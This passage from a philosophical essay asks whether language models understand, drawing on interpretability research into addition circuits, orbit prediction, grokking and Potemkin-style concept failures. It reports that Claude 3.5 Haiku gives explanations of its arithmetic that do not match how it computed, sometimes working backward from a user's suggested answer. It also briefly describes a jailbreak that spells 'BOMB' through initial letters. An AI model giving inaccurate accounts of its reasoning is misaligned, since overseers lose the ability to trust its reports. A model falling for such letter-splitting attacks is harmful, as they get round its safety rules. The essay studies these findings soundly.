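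These findings support accounts that explain understanding as having a model of the subject, and they show the connections among states that inferential role theory requires. They cannot settle whether grasping depends on consciousness, as Bourget claims. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a language model experiences anything. In the commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors say the results should modestly raise our estimate of the chance that it does, but add that consciousness may require a living brain.

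Searle could accept all of these results, because they show how particular programs work and his claim is about programs in general. For the same reason, failed swaps wouldn't have supported him. He could also say that the word "spider" in the researchers' list means something to the people who read it, and ask what makes the pattern about spiders for the model. Swapping patterns can show what the model does with them, but someone who rejects functionalism will want more than that.

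### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can also compare the reasons a model gives for an answer with how it reached that answer. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They broke its internal activity into features, patterns across many artificial neurons that ideally each correspond to one recognisable concept, and worked out how these features affected one another.

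The researchers found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 by parallel routes. One route adds something near 36 to something near 60 and estimates a total near 92. Another uses a memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it had got this, its reply described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The nine adders do carry a digit from one column to the next, but the researchers found no such steps in Haiku.

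Haiku can get the right answer, 95, and give a good justification that a teacher would accept from a pupil. But it doesn't draw the answer from the reasons it gives, as Hills's account requires. This counts against Haiku understanding why 95 is right, at least in the way that a pupil who carries the one and knows why understands it.

Haiku is still doing more than reciting a memorised answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used the same feature for adding 6 and 9 when it had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a list of academic references. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. A memorised answer to "36 + 59" would not have helped the model predict it. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

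Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), describe an even less familiar method in three mid-sized models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. These models represent numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring, and appear to add by rotating it. A clock hand can add in the same way. On a dial with ten hours, a hand that starts at 6 and moves forward by 9 ends at 5, the last digit of 15. A person could add this way and know why it works, so the method's oddness isn't evidence against understanding. But finding the method doesn't show that the model knows why it works, just as finding the wiring of an adding circuit wouldn't show that the circuit does.

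A model's account of its working is sometimes true. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku showed its steps for the square root of 0.64, it did compute the square root of 64. For the cosine of 23,423, its written steps included using a calculator, which it didn't have, and it seemed to be guessing. In another case, the user suggested an answer and Haiku worked backward from it to produce its steps. A reader who saw only the written working couldn't reliably tell these cases apart.

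People also give false accounts of why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had made any difference. A model's false explanation doesn't prove that it lacks understanding, any more than the shoppers' false explanations prove that they understood nothing about stockings.

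The comparison only partly excuses Haiku. Dehaene and colleagues say that people can report their own thinking mainly when it is slow and step-by-step. A pupil who carries a 1 is thinking this way, and can usually tell the teacher that she carried it. Haiku described such a method without having used it. Its explanation shows that it can produce the schoolbook reasons, but is poor evidence that it used them.

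Models can sometimes report their internal states correctly. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in it, then added the pattern for a word such as "lightning" to its state while it was reading the question. It named the word in most trials. Fenoglio thinks results like this show only that a state caused a report, not that the model has committed itself to anything. He holds that no test of ability could show such a commitment, so the results of these tests, including failures like Haiku's false story about carrying, can't be evidence for or against his view.

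### Predicting orbits without the law of force

A system can make excellent predictions without grasping what makes them true. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict orbits very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, which according to Newton depends on the masses of the planet and its sun and on the square of the distance between them. When the researchers looked for a formula that fitted the network's answers, they found a different, nonsensical one for each sample of solar systems.

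On accounts like Hills's and de Regt's, this is evidence against the network's understanding why the planets move as they do. It could still have learnt something about them, just as Kepler described the orbits and understood a good deal about them decades before Newton explained them. Unlike a chatbot, the network hadn't been trained on physics texts, so the result doesn't show what a chatbot would do. A critic could add that predicting positions didn't require the network to represent forces, and that a little extra training may be a poor way to find out what it does represent.

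Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to networks that had learnt Othello. These networks tended to treat different boards as the same if they had the same legal moves. This seems to conflict with the earlier discovery that such a network's internal state contains the whole board. Perhaps a network can represent all 64 squares but still rely mostly on what determines the legal next moves when it is given a new task.

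Some networks go from memorising cases to using a rule. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recount how a researcher forgot to stop a training run before going on holiday. The network had seemed only to memorise its examples, but with the extra training it suddenly began to get new ones right. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this effect in 2022 and called it grokking. The network's complexity typically falls when this happens, as if one short method had replaced a long list of answers. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues examined a small network that had learnt in this way to add on a clock with 113 hours, and found that it added by rotation. It had started out like the pupil in the multiplication class who recites answers, and ended up like the one who can carry but may not know why carrying works.

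### Defining a concept and misapplying it

A language model can explain a concept correctly and then fail to apply it, just as it can with a reason. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The title refers to the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the word, GPT-4o recognised that it didn't rhyme.

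The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, the failure rate was 55 per cent for recognising examples and 40 per cent each for producing and editing them. The researchers scaled the 55 per cent figure so that pure guessing would score 100 per cent, which means it corresponds to about 28 wrong answers in every hundred. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to those of models in late 2026.

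If understanding a concept means having a set of abilities, these models had one without reliably having the others. How much this should worry us depends on how often people do the same, and many students can define irony but misidentify it. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because someone who answers the key questions correctly has usually understood the concept. If models go wrong in ways that people don't, their correct answers are weaker evidence of understanding. The study doesn't show that the models had no concept at all, and it can't show what was missing inside them because it looked only at their answers.

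Another failure had a more specific cause. In 2023 Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5 versions of a story that psychologists use to test whether children can keep track of other people's beliefs. In the usual version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes that it contains chocolate. The model got this right, but it often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent and the person could see the popcorn. Keller and Eisenmann report that Pi and colleagues found in 2025 that many such errors disappeared when the story explained what a transparent bag lets people see. The models seem to have had more trouble with transparency than with beliefs. A theorist like Harnad, who thinks that some words need a connection to the senses, might have expected this from a system that had learnt about transparency only by reading.

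Looking inside a model can also reveal a correct answer with no concept behind it. A user trying to get round the safety rules of Claude 3.5 Haiku asked it to join the initial letters of four words, which spelt "BOMB". Lindsey and colleagues found that the model worked out the letters separately and never combined them into an internal representation of the word, so it could connect the word with bombs only after writing it. In the spider question, the model instead used a concept that it never put into words, a difference that a Turing test would not detect.

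### Understanding by degrees

Because of mixed results like these, Beckmann and Queloz think it is a mistake to ask whether language models as a class understand. We should ask which mechanism a model is using for a particular task. They start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections, and they distinguish three kinds, each of which builds on the one before:

- Conceptual understanding connects the many ways in which one thing can appear.
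- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding connects many facts by a rule.

The Othello network's record of the board resembles the second kind, and the network that learnt to add on a clock is a good candidate for the third. Beckmann and Queloz's evidence for conceptual understanding is a feature that Adly Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, and it responds most strongly only to that bridge. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

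A sceptic can object that any system that predicts text well must have internal states that correlate with things in the world, and that such correlations don't amount to concepts. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a feature must also cause the model's behaviour and help explain its success. This is the right kind of reply, but the bridge experiment only partly supports it. Forcing a feature to ten times its maximum shows that it can affect the output, but not what it does at ordinary strength. The spider experiment is better evidence, because the researchers replaced one pattern with another and the model gave the answer that matched the new pattern.

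The features may be partly a product of the method. Researchers find them by training a second network to describe the language model's states as combinations of a few patterns from a very large set. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that this can split one concept into several or pick up statistical accidents. An earlier attempt to interpret single neurons did worse. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2. About a thousand explanations predicted a neuron's behaviour well, but the vast majority did not.

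Searle would object that none of these three kinds of organisation is a kind of meaning. Like Mollo and Millière, Beckmann and Queloz explain content partly by function, so their scale is open to the same doubt about whether training selected the bridge feature for tracking the bridge or only for matching what people write about it.

Keller and Eisenmann also reject an all-or-nothing view. They think people who conclude from a failed test that a model has no understanding are ignoring how much such abilities vary among humans. They are right that one failure proves little, but it is hard to say how much a model understands when its abilities aren't connected. Haiku can state the rule for carrying and has a working method for adding, but in the sum that Lindsey and colleagues traced, the two were unconnected. If understanding means grasping connections, the missing connection counts against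 Haiku's understanding of addition, however well each part works.
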